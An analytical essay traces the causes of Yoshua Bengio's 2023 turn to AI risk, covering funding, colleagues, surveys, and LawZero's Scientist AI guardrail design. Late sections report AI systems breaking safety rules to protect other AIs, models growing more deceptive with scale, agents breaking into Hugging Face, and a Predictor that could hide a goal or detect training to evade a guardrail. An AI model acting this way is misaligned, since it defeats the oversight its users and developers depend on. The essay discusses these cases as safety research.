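Bengio supervised Krueger's master's degree. Krueger then did his doctorate under Aaron Courville, another Mila professor, and stayed at Mila until 2021, apart from an internship with Google DeepMind's safety team in 2018. He ran AI safety meetups at Mila and organized an online group for people who wanted to enter the field. One commenter in *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* wrote in 2017 that Krueger had "played a significant role" in getting Bengio more interested in safety. In a May 2023 discussion, *Yoshua Bengio How Rogue AIs May Arise*,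 another commenter wrote that Krueger had many conversations with Bengio about alignment during his doctorate and "gets a lot of credit" for Bengio's taking the risk seriously.

Bengio remembers it differently. He told Obsolete that Krueger was very concerned about these questions as a student, but that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention".

Bengio's recollection deserves considerable weight because it doesn't flatter him. He admits that he mostly ignored a student who was worried about the right problem. The two commenters didn't explain how they knew what they reported, and they wrote in online communities close to AI safety, where people were more likely to notice Krueger's efforts than other influences on Bengio.

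The accounts can be partly reconciled, since Bengio was talking about Krueger's time as his master's student and the 2023 commenter was describing the doctorate that followed. Bengio also first encountered the idea of existential risk from AI around the time Krueger arrived. In his June 2023 FAQ, he wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. Krueger may well have introduced him to it, even if he did not convince him that it was urgent.

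Krueger told the committee that he had seen more researchers become concerned over time, but he did not take credit for changing Bengio's mind, either there or when he described his career to Mattila.

### Did Krueger's influence come before the grant?

In 2014 Bengio gave a tutorial at a Canadian AI conference in Montreal, and a master's student in the audience asked him about existential risk. The student recalled in the May 2023 discussion that Bengio jokingly asked whether the student was a journalist, then said AI was still very far from such concerns. The 2017 commenter who found Bengio dismissive at a conference "3 years ago" was also describing 2014 and may be the same person, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence.

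Bengio was still joking about "artificial stupidity" in January 2016, when Krueger had been in Montreal for more than two years. A year later Bengio was planning safety research and had probably applied to Open Philanthropy. His interest seems to have grown mostly during 2016, or at least to have become visible then, and Krueger was at Mila throughout. The commenter who credited Krueger was responding to news of the award, so the influence they described came before the money.

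Krueger may have helped bring about the grant. In the same discussion, one person had heard a rumor that he was among the main people pushing the safety initiative at Mila, and another confirmed it. Open Philanthropy also met several of Bengio's students before deciding to fund him. It didn't name them, but Krueger would have been an obvious student to talk to because he organized safety meetups.

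If Krueger made Bengio willing to apply for AI safety funding in 2016, and also more willing to believe in the danger from AI in 2023, then the grant and the 2023 turn share a cause. They would be correlated even if the grant had no effect on Bengio.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Imagine 100 laboratories, 20 of which have a persistent student like Krueger. Half of those 20 win a safety grant, compared with 4 of the other 80. Later, 60 percent of the professors who had such a student become alarmed about AI, compared with 10 percent of the rest, and the grants make no difference to anyone. Among the 14 professors with grants, the expected number who become alarmed is

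10 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 6.4

or 46 percent. Among the 86 without grants it is

10 × 0.6 + 76 × 0.1 = 13.6

or 16 percent. The professors with grants are almost three times as likely to become alarmed, and an observer who did not know about the students could easily give the money the credit.

However, the grant could have strengthened an existing influence. A large award led by Bengio may have made a taboo subject more respectable at Mila and drawn in students who had avoided the meetups. Comparing attendance before and after the summer of 2017 would be a simple test of this, but nobody appears to have published figures.

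### Did the grant pay Krueger or other safety students?

No public record shows that the grant paid Krueger, but it could have. Bengio's share of the money also covered his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal. If Courville, one of the professors who led Mila, was among them, his students could have received some of the money. The foundation did not name those co-investigators, and the preprints of Krueger's papers from those years do not list a funder.

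Even if the grant paid Krueger's stipend, it probably added little to his influence on Bengio. Krueger had been in Montreal for four years by then, he had entered the field because of AI risk, and Mila had plenty of other money for students. The grant would have mattered only if he would otherwise have left or changed his subject, and nothing in his career suggests he would have dropped the subject.

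A student who took up safety because of the grant would be much better evidence. The money was enough for about four students in Bengio's group, but neither Mila nor Open Philanthropy has named them. One candidate is Tegan Maharaj, who wrote the paper on hidden incentives with Krueger. By October 2023 Maharaj was at the University of Toronto and had written a paper on the risks of advanced AI with Bengio and Krueger. This suggests interest in safety at Mila extended beyond Krueger. But there is no evidence that the grant funded Maharaj, and Maharaj does not appear to have said publicly whether students changed Bengio's views.

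Bengio's description of himself also counts against the idea that funded students had a strong effect on him. He told Obsolete that about 0.1 percent of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to existential risk, and that by the fall of 2023 it was perhaps 5 percent. He was laughing as he said it, so the numbers are not measurements. But if 0.1 percent were accurate, only about one in 33 groups the size of Bengio's, which had 30 students and postdoctoral researchers, would have included even one interested person. A professor with four students working on catastrophic risk would have been very unusual, yet Bengio compares himself to "many people in machine learning" when he explains why he ignored the subject.

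He may have forgotten, or his students may have worked on safety problems that had little to do with extinction. As the McGill papers show, a student could easily have spent four years making reinforcement learning more predictable without giving Bengio a reason to fear for his grandchild.

### Did Open Philanthropy's staff influence him?

For the foundation's contacts to have mattered, the planned meetings had to take place, Bengio himself had to attend, and the discussion had to cover why advanced AI might be catastrophic, not just his projects. He then had to remember those reasons in 2023, or at least be more willing to accept them.

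The planned contact was only about four conversations in four years and an early visit, mainly to meet Bengio's co-investigators. Krueger, by comparison, spent about eight years at the same institute as Bengio.

Workshops could have added much more contact. Open Philanthropy thought members of Bengio's laboratory would be valuable participants in future AI safety workshops, and a student who attended one might have brought its arguments back to Montreal. But it is not publicly known which members attended, if any, or whether Bengio did.

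The subject of the conversations is less of a problem. The foundation wanted to understand how Bengio's research was likely to be valuable, which is hard to discuss for long without discussing what the research is supposed to prevent. An adviser who doubted part of his plan would have had to explain which dangers it failed to address. Bengio could have learned a lot from such an argument, especially if it continued by email or in unpublicized visits.

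There is little sign that he did. Bengio told Ford that he was not concerned about superintelligence, probably after the visit and the first conversation had taken place. He has since credited Russell. None of the people he thanked in his August 2023 essay is known to have worked for the foundation.

Open Philanthropy's staff do not appear to have claimed any influence on Bengio either. Daniel Dewey, the program officer who planned to work closely with the professors, would be the most useful witness. If the foundation believed it had influenced Bengio, it had a reason to publicize such a large success, but also a reason to keep quiet, since critics could use the claim to dismiss his warnings as his funder's opinions. Its silence is therefore only weak evidence against influence, but together with Bengio's silence it makes this the least supported of the three explanations.

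### Whom did Bengio turn to in 2023?

Bengio had safety researchers to consult when he changed his mind. He thanked Krueger in both his May essay on rogue AI and his August essay about his change of mind. But these relationships support the first hypothesis only if the grant brought the researchers into the field or put them in touch with Bengio.

Bengio thanked 15 people in the August essay but did not explain what each had done. Such thanks often go to people who commented on a draft. The list includes Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, and only Krueger, Sören Mindermann and Niki Howe have a known record in safety research.

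Krueger was in Montreal four years before the grant. By 2023 he had left Mila and was a professor at Cambridge. He later returned to Montreal as a professor, and Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* describes his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI.

**Mindermann** did his doctorate at Oxford under Yarin Gal, with funding from Google, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*. He joined Mila afterward, according to SCAI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025), and worked under Bengio as scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report. So the 2017 grant did not fund his training. Bengio's new interest in safety may well have led to Mindermann's move to Montreal, rather than the reverse, though neither biography dates the move. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the grant.

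Howe wrote a safety paper with Krueger in 2022, which CIFAR's page *David Krueger* lists among his publications. This suggests that Krueger's network still reached people around Bengio after the grant was due to end. It is not publicly known who paid for Howe's work. If the grant did, Howe would be a good example of someone it supported who was still close to Bengio when he changed his mind.

The other people on the list include Jean-Pierre Falet, Nasim Rahaman and Joseph Viviano. No public record connects any of them with the 2017 grant, though some could have received money from it. There is also no public evidence that any of the 15 were at Mila because of safety funding.

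By the fall of 2023, Bengio's circle extended far beyond Montreal. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published that October with Bengio as the first of 24 authors, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. His coauthors included Krueger, Maharaj and Mindermann, but also Hinton, Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and their affiliations ranged from Tsinghua University to Oxford. Bengio was one of the most cited scientists in the world, and once he had said publicly that he was worried about AI risk, he did not need a six-year-old grant to find people who would discuss it with him.

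Bengio's concern about AI risk also attracted new safety researchers and money to Montreal. Manifund's *Relocating to Montreal to work full time on AI safety* is a later appeal by two researchers, Damiano and Pietro, for flights, accommodation and other moving costs. Mila was to pay their salaries, and they named Bengio as their supervisor and described him as "vocal and committed to AI safety". One donor supported them because working in person was important at the start of a new research project and the cost was low. A similar record of the researchers, supervisors and expenses funded by the 2017 grant would make it much easier to tell whether the grant had put anyone near Bengio by 2023.

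The grant's most plausible contribution to this circle is therefore indirect: it may have kept Mila a comfortable place for Krueger and his friends to work on safety until 2021, so that more of them stayed in touch with Bengio. He could then have asked former colleagues for advice before he was ready to approach strangers. This would have helped most in the winter of 2023, when he was still unsure what he thought and had not yet warned anyone publicly. But the surviving acknowledgements date from May and August, after he had signed the open letter.

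### Who started the extinction statement?

Krueger's clearest claim to a role in the events of 2023 concerns the statement on extinction risk that Bengio signed in May. He told the parliamentary committee that he initiated it, and said the same in his interview with Mattila and on his forum page.

The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that published the statement, describes it as its own. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does not mention Krueger, and the following week it said in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that it had written the statement. Both accounts can be true, because Krueger could have proposed a short statement and left the Center to write it, collect the signatures and publish it.

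The idea fits what Krueger had argued a few months earlier. In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview posted in January 2023, he doubted that researchers could ever make alignment reliable enough to be safe. He therefore thought people would have to agree not to build or release some systems, which would require support from many academics, not just "the die hard people" who were already convinced. A single sentence that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies could all sign was a good way to get that support.

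The statement did not change Bengio's mind. He had signed the open letter two months earlier and, eight days before the statement appeared, had published his own argument that a rogue AI was possible. At most, Krueger gave him an opportunity to say publicly what he already believed. It isn't known whether Krueger asked him to sign, but Krueger would not have needed Open Philanthropy to introduce them, because Bengio had supervised his master's degree.

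## Did similar researchers turn without a grant, or fail to turn with one?

Both happened. Geoffrey Hinton began warning of human extinction in the same spring as Bengio, and there is no public sign that he ever had a similar grant. Joelle Pineau shared the 2017 grant and now calls talk of an AI apocalypse irresponsible. A safety grant was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a senior AI researcher to reach Bengio's position.

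| Researcher | Grant for AI safety research before 2023 | Public warnings of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes, two thirds of the 2017 grant | Yes, from 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | None known | Yes, from 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | None known | No, he rejected them in 2023 |
| Joelle Pineau | Yes, part of the 2017 grant | No, she criticizes them |
| Doina Precup | Yes, part of the 2017 grant | No public position known |
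| Stuart Russell | Yes, through his center at Berkeley | Yes, but he made the argument before the funding |

### Hinton turned at the same time

Hinton is the closest match to Bengio. They shared a Turing Award for the same kind of work and had similar worries before 2023. According to The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton disliked autonomous weapons and feared that "bad actors" would use AI to spread fake news, but he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat".

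He changed his mind because he came to think computers might learn better than people do. He told PBS that for about 50 years he had expected AI to improve by becoming more like the brain. Then he "very suddenly" realized that the digital systems researchers were building might already be learning better than the brain. The New Statesman reports that he had long believed machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. One thing that shocked him was that PaLM, a Google large language model, could explain why a joke was funny.

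Hinton left Google in early May 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that he resigned specifically so he could share his concerns. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, adds that Hinton, then 75, gave his age as part of the reason. Hinton has since put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

Hinton's account supports the rival hypothesis that new AI systems changed Bengio's mind, though one of the systems that influenced Hinton came from his own employer, not OpenAI. It also weakens the idea that Bengio needed years of preparation. Bengio had read Russell's book by 2019 and accepted much of its argument. Hinton says he had ignored the subject, yet he reached a similar conclusion within weeks of Bengio.

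The comparison has some weaknesses. Hinton may have had safety funding that never became public, though he would have had little need of it at Google. Bengio signed the open letter more than a month before Hinton left Google, and if his example made it easier for Hinton to speak out, the two cases are not independent. Hinton could also be wrong about how sudden his change was, for the same reasons Bengio could be wrong about his.

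### LeCun did not

LeCun saw the same systems as Bengio and drew a different conclusion. The Decoder noted that he and his employer, Meta, were not among the signatories of the extinction statement in May 2023. The next month, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, in Toronto's Munk Debates. LeCun argued that AI would not cause extinction because "we will find ways to make it safe", as people had done with every other technology (Snyder, 2023, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*). According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he has also called existential fears "preposterous" and compared them to those of an "apocalyptic cult".

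He called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary" and was less impressed by it than Bengio came to be. Bengio was still saying something close to this in early March 2023, but he changed his assessment over the following weeks.

In GZERO Media's *GZERO AI Video*, the podcast host Taylor Owen relays Bengio's view that he and LeCun agree a catastrophe is possible but differ over how soon it could happen and whether companies can prevent it. This is a generous reading of LeCun, who had flatly denied that AI would lead to extinction. But contact with safety researchers might well have changed one of the beliefs at issue, namely how hard it is to make a very capable system safe.

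On that belief, LeCun's case gives the first hypothesis some support. He had no known safety grant, and he stayed confident that engineers would solve the problem. But he had heard the opposing argument from Russell in 2019 and was not persuaded. Hinton became alarmed without any known program of contact with safety researchers. Their temperaments could explain the difference as much as their funding does. Their jobs could too, since LeCun stayed at Meta while Hinton left Google so he could speak about the risks.

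### Pineau and Precup had the same grant

The two McGill professors are a more direct test because Open Philanthropy funded them at the same time as Bengio and for the same purpose.

After leaving Meta in May 2025, Pineau said in the University Affairs interview *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty* that she became more skeptical when people turned to "science-fiction scenarios" such as AI dominating humanity. She saw no realistic mechanism that would make this the most likely outcome. She argued that such scenarios assume exponential growth will continue, which is rare in the physical world, and that AI may run short of energy. She considered it irresponsible to announce an imminent technological apocalypse, and compared the effects of frightening people to the fear of vaccines that has brought back measles.

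She had not changed her mind by May 2026, when she was chief AI officer at Cohere. She told AFP that some people had scared the public about AI instead of helping it understand "the real risks", according to The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026). She listed these as lost jobs, data privacy and infrastructure security.

Pineau does take some severe risks seriously. Her teams at Meta tested whether their models could help someone invent chemical or biological weapons, and they decided not to release a system that could copy a person's voice from a single sample. She and Bengio disagree partly about the burden of proof. She asks whether an AI takeover is the most likely outcome, while he argues that even a small chance of one justifies great caution, so they could accept the same probability and still give the public different advice.

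Precup is harder to classify because she does not appear to have made any public statement on catastrophic risk. The Gairdner Foundation's *Doina Precup* lists her as a research director at Google DeepMind, but her employer is probably not the reason for her silence. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, signed the extinction statement and told Fortune in 2026 that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. Many researchers don't comment on the subject in public, so Precup's silence is weak evidence of what she believes.

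Pineau is therefore the only clear case of someone who received the money and did not turn to AI risk. Her case is good evidence against the claim that such a grant is enough, but weaker evidence against the claim that Bengio's grant affected him. Her share of the money was smaller, and she was also working at Facebook, spending about 80 percent of her time in industry in recent years. Open Philanthropy's staff may also have had much less contact with her than with Bengio.

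Pineau's jobs could also explain her opinions. According to Snyder, Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez said in April 2023 that worries "informed by science fiction" could crowd out real concerns. But Pineau may have joined Cohere partly because she already agreed with him.

Other professors at Mila also disagreed with Bengio. Blake Richards of McGill and Guillaume Lajoie of the Université de Montréal wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in Noema with Blaise Agüera y Arcas. It argues that a focus on extinction may distract society from the harm AI is doing now, and that researchers can reduce the existential risk by working on present problems, without making that risk a global priority. It is unknown whether Richards or Lajoie received any of the 2017 grant, so they don't belong in the table. But working at the same institute as Bengio and Krueger evidently did not convince them.

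### Did the rest of the field change its mind?

A large survey suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 also shortened the timelines of researchers who had no safety funding, as one would expect if the models were enough to shorten Bengio's.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports Grace, Stewart and colleagues' October 2023 survey of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of the people they reached. They had asked many of the same questions fourteen months earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

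The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told people to consider when this would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The 1,714 people whose answers Grace and colleagues used each gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's answers, showing the probability that person gave to human-level AI by year t, and then averaged the curves:

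F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

The averaged curve reached 50 percent in 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey, so the date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Obsolete describes 2047 as the median respondent's estimate, but it comes from the averaged curve, and the median respondent's estimate may differ.

The estimated date depends heavily on the wording of the question. When respondents gave a probability for a set number of years, the average reached 50 percent after 34 years, but when they gave a number of years for a set probability, the answer was 17 years. Others were asked a similar-sounding question, when machines could do every occupation, and their average reached 50 percent only in 2116. But all these estimates were earlier than those made in 2022, when the combined estimate was 37 years and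 the date for occupations was 2164. The survey is therefore much better evidence that timelines became shorter than of when human-level AI will arrive.

Safety grants can't explain the shift, because the safety field was still too small to move the average of such a large sample. The cause must have reached the whole AI field. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious candidates, although the survey had no question about why people had changed their minds.

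But researchers did not become more worried about extinction. The average probability they gave to AI causing human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 15.7 percent in 2022 and 16.2 percent in 2023, and the median was 5 percent both times. Only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the survey could have missed a change of a few percentage points. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the average chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent.

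This fits the distinction between Bengio's two premises. By 2023, the new systems had led many researchers to expect human-level AI sooner, but had not changed how dangerous they thought it would be. More than half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, yet very few of them devoted their careers to reducing that risk, and the survey can't explain why Bengio did.

People who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median probability of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, which would support the first hypothesis, but Grace and colleagues point out that people who are already worried may think about it more.

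The survey is also limited because most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have had unusual views. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and offered $50 to reduce this problem, and their checks found no large bias. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the 2022 one, but the answers of researchers from the original two were very similar to everyone else's. Open Philanthropy paid for the survey and Bengio responded to it, but neither is likely to have produced the 13-year shift, since most of the questions repeated earlier wording and Bengio was one of many respondents.

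### How much can a few cases show?

Hinton's turn shows that a pioneer of deep learning could become alarmed without a known grant, but not that Bengio would have. The grant might have made a small difference to someone like Bengio even if it would have made none to someone like Hinton.

Six people are far too few to detect a small effect. Leaving out Precup, whose views are unknown, and Russell, who held his before the funding, one of the two remaining grant holders turned and so did one of the two without a grant. Suppose a grant raised the chance of turning from 85 to 90 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about

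7.84 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

professors with grants and another 680 without. There have never been that many professors with safety grants like Bengio's.

A larger sample would not remove the selection bias, since Open Philanthropy looked for people already somewhat sympathetic to its concerns. Russell, the clearest example, had set out his version of the alignment problem by 2014, before Open Philanthropy began funding the field. Counting him as a success for the grants would mistake the reason for his funding for its result.

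A fairer test would compare professors who narrowly won safety funding with those who narrowly missed it. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition would be a good place to start because it ranked many applicants at once. If the narrow winners were more likely than the narrow losers to warn of catastrophe after 2023, the money would be a plausible reason. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

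### What does Bengio's silence imply?

Bengio doesn't mention the grant when he explains his change of mind. Even without better data, one can use Bayes' rule to calculate, under different assumptions, how this omission affects the probability that the grant contributed noticeably to his turn.

All the inputs are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with a 30 percent probability that the grant mattered. They think Bengio would be 60 percent likely not to mention it if it did, since people forget old influences, and 95 percent likely not to mention it if it did not. The new probability is

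(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 21 percent

His silence lowers the probability by about nine percentage points. Other assumptions give different results:

| Starting probability that the grant mattered | Chance of silence if it mattered | Chance of silence if it did not | Probability after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 7% |
| 30% | 30% | 95% | 12% |
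| 30% | 60% | 95% | 21% |
| 30% | 90% | 95% | 29% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% | 39% |

The starting probability matters most. Hinton's case is a reason to choose a fairly low one, because it shows that a similar scientist could turn without a grant. Bengio's silence hardly matters if the grant worked through conversations he has forgotten, because his chance of staying silent would then be close to the 90 percent in the fourth row, where the probability falls by only one point.

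### What did a small chance of influence cost?

The second calculation concerns credit. Suppose, again only for illustration, that Bengio had an 85 percent chance of turning without the grant and a 90 percent chance with it. The whole $2.4 million then bought five percentage points, and the cost per expected turn was

$2.4 million ÷ 0.05 = $48 million

If a foundation made many such grants, each raising a scientist's chance of turning by five percentage points, it would spend $48 million for every additional scientist who turned. With an effect of one point the cost would be $240 million, and with ten points it would be $24 million. The more convincing ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, the less the grant could have added. If Bengio had an 85 percent chance of turning without the grant, it could have added at most 15 points, at a cost of at least $16 million per expected turn.

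The $48 million figure also counts the full cost of the grant against a benefit that Open Philanthropy never listed among its aims. Counting only the $1.6 million for Bengio's side reduces the figure to $32 million, and any value in the research and training would reduce it further.

Counting additional scientists leaves out the effect of making a scientist turn sooner, but counting years of work on AI risk includes both effects. If Bengio works on the problem for ten years after turning, and the grant raised his chance of turning by five percentage points, it added 0.05 × 10, or half an expected year, so the $2.4 million grant cost $4.8 million per year. If the grant also had a 20 percent chance of bringing forward by one year a turn that would have happened anyway, it added another 0.2 expected years, and the cost falls to $2.4 million ÷ 0.7, or about $3.4 million per year.

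There is little sign that the grant made Bengio turn earlier. He signed the open letter only about five weeks before Hinton left Google. Even if the grant could explain that whole gap, the gain would be small, and Hinton's need to resign first may explain part of it. Those weeks could still have been worth more than the same time later, since few scientists of Bengio's standing were warning the public in April 2023.

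## Did the grant prepare the safety work Bengio has done since 2023?

The grant probably did little to prepare this work. Bengio's current safety work grew mainly out of his own research on reasoning, and none of the researchers on the two papers that acknowledge the grant co-wrote his main safety proposals. Nearly all the known funding for his safety research came after he turned to AI risk in 2023.

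### What did Open Philanthropy fund at Mila after 2017?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed the 2017 grant. In November 2021, a few months after the four years were due to end, it gave Mila $237,931 to study AI consciousness and moral patienthood, the question of which beings matter morally for their own sake. The money was for students, postdoctoral researchers, publications and workshops. Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* mentions only the July 2017 award as earlier support for the institute, though it would have been a natural place to mention a recent renewal of the safety funding.

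The foundation's list of grants under Mila's old name also shows no renewal, but it is weaker evidence because it omits a later award of $2 million over two years for Mila's research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy made that award after the November 2021 grant, reportedly in May 2024. It provided $1 million a year, two thirds more per year than the 2017 grant, but the foundation did not say how much of it, if any, was for Bengio. Open Philanthropy also paid $50,000 for a workshop at Mila on human-level AI, led by Professor Jacob Steinhardt.

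If the 2024 date is right, Open Philanthropy had no known grant for technical safety research at Mila for almost three years. During that time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and Bengio gave his first public warnings.

### What does Bengio do now?

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what harm it might cause. The second edition came out in 2026. The job requires a scientist many governments trust, and Bengio had that standing long before 2017.

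Bengio now does most of his research at LawZero, where he is scientific director. Sam Ramadori runs it as co-president and executive director. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, whose other members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio told Goldman that the board would help with decisions that are not only technical, such as whom to work with and how to keep LawZero's methods from becoming "a tool of domination".

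LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million. Its donors included the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, according to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail*. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that a Gates Foundation grant then helped bring the total above $35 million. Goldman also lists Coefficient Giving among the backers but does not say how much it gave.

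Governments have since promised much more. In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The same month, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation in a joint declaration on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On September 16 the two countries announced a joint commitment of C$300 million (about US$216 million), or about 90 times the 2017 grant, although LawZero (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" that amount. LawZero plans to open a Berlin office and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada with Hypertec and 5C, according to Riehl (2026),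 in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

So far LawZero has published theory and research papers but no finished system. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. One of its studies, listed on its research page, discusses whether a neural network could detect that it is in training. Developers often switch off random parts of a network while they train it, and sometimes add a different kind of random noise when they use it. A network that could tell the two apart might behave well in training and differently afterwards.

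Bengio still warns publicly about AI. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own, broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Two months later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He wants institutions and treaties to manage AI, somewhat as they manage nuclear weapons. In October he wrote an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, urging those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

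### How would Scientist AI work?

Scientist AI is Bengio's proposal for an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three parts: affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. It proposes limiting the first two and increasing the third.

The fullest early description is by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose two main components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Neither component commits itself to a single theory. In the standard notation of Bayesian statistics, the probability of a theory T, given data D, is

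P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

P(T) is how plausible the theory was beforehand, and P(D | T) is how well it predicts the data. The probability of an answer y to a question x is then an average over all the theories, with more weight on the more probable ones:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) × P(T | D)

Such a system can serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a limit people have chosen. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose there are two theories about the patch, and an inspection then finds that it changes the login code.

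| | The patch is harmless | The patch opens a security hole |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the inspection | 95% | 5% |
| Chance that such a patch would change the login code | 10% | 80% |
| Product of the two | 0.095 | 0.040 |
| Probability after the inspection | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Chance of serious harm if installed | 0.1% | 50% |

The estimated chance of harm is

0.704 × 0.001 + 0.296 × 0.5 ≈ 14.9 percent

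If the limit is 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent and allow it. Averaging is safer here because the less likely theory predicts the higher risk.

Bengio and colleagues also expect Scientist AI to help human scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, and to help researchers build more intelligent systems safely. They argue that it should become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring it closer to that solution. They contrast this with current models, some of which have become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

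### What changed in the 2026 design

In July 2026 LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which makes a mathematical case for the safety of Scientist AI. The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. A second network, the Explainer, generates statements that might help answer a question, such as a sketch of a proof for a mathematical conjecture, and the Predictor estimates their probability too.

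The Predictor can answer immediately or average its answers over several theories proposed by the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare the first method to fast, intuitive thinking and the second to slow, deliberate thinking. The slower method should be more coherent, but it may miss rare dangers. If a theory that predicts a disaster has a 1 percent probability, and the Explainer proposes ten theories at random in proportion to their probability, it has about a 90 percent chance of missing that theory. The Explainer would have to learn to propose unlikely but dangerous theories more often, and the Predictor would have to correct for this when averaging.

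The largest change from an ordinary language model is in the training data. A language model learns to continue text people have written. If people often write that they want to survive or protect their friends, the model may learn to act as if it wants these things too. *AI Safety* suggests that this could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so doesn't help with the tasks users gave them.

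To avoid this, a program would label each statement before training. If someone wrote in 2024 that AI systems deserve to survive, the data would record that this person made the claim on that date, without presenting it as true. The Predictor would then learn to explain why people make such claims rather than make them itself. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts. Bengio and colleagues describe what this labeling must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

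Their second requirement is that training must never depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Companies usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so the chatbots learn to give answers that people like. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, so training would not reward it for an answer that pleased a user or changed an event.

The guardrail is different too. Instead of applying a fixed limit, it compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. It converts each probability p into log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], and blocks the action if the difference is greater than a threshold α. Suppose that the old software has a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm if nobody installs the patch. The difference is

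ln(0.149 ÷ 0.851) − ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 2.15

With α = 1, the guardrail would block the patch. But if the old software had a 10 percent chance of causing harm, the difference would be only about 0.45, and the guardrail would allow it. This makes sense when doing nothing is dangerous, although it also means a guardrail can approve an action with a 14.9 percent chance of serious harm.

### Would a predictor stay free of goals?

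A very capable Predictor could have a hidden goal and give false answers to pursue it, but Bengio and colleagues say this is very unlikely to happen by accident. To get a harmful action past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that only a tiny share of possible Predictors would do this, and that nothing in the training would favor those few. They use these assumptions to prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

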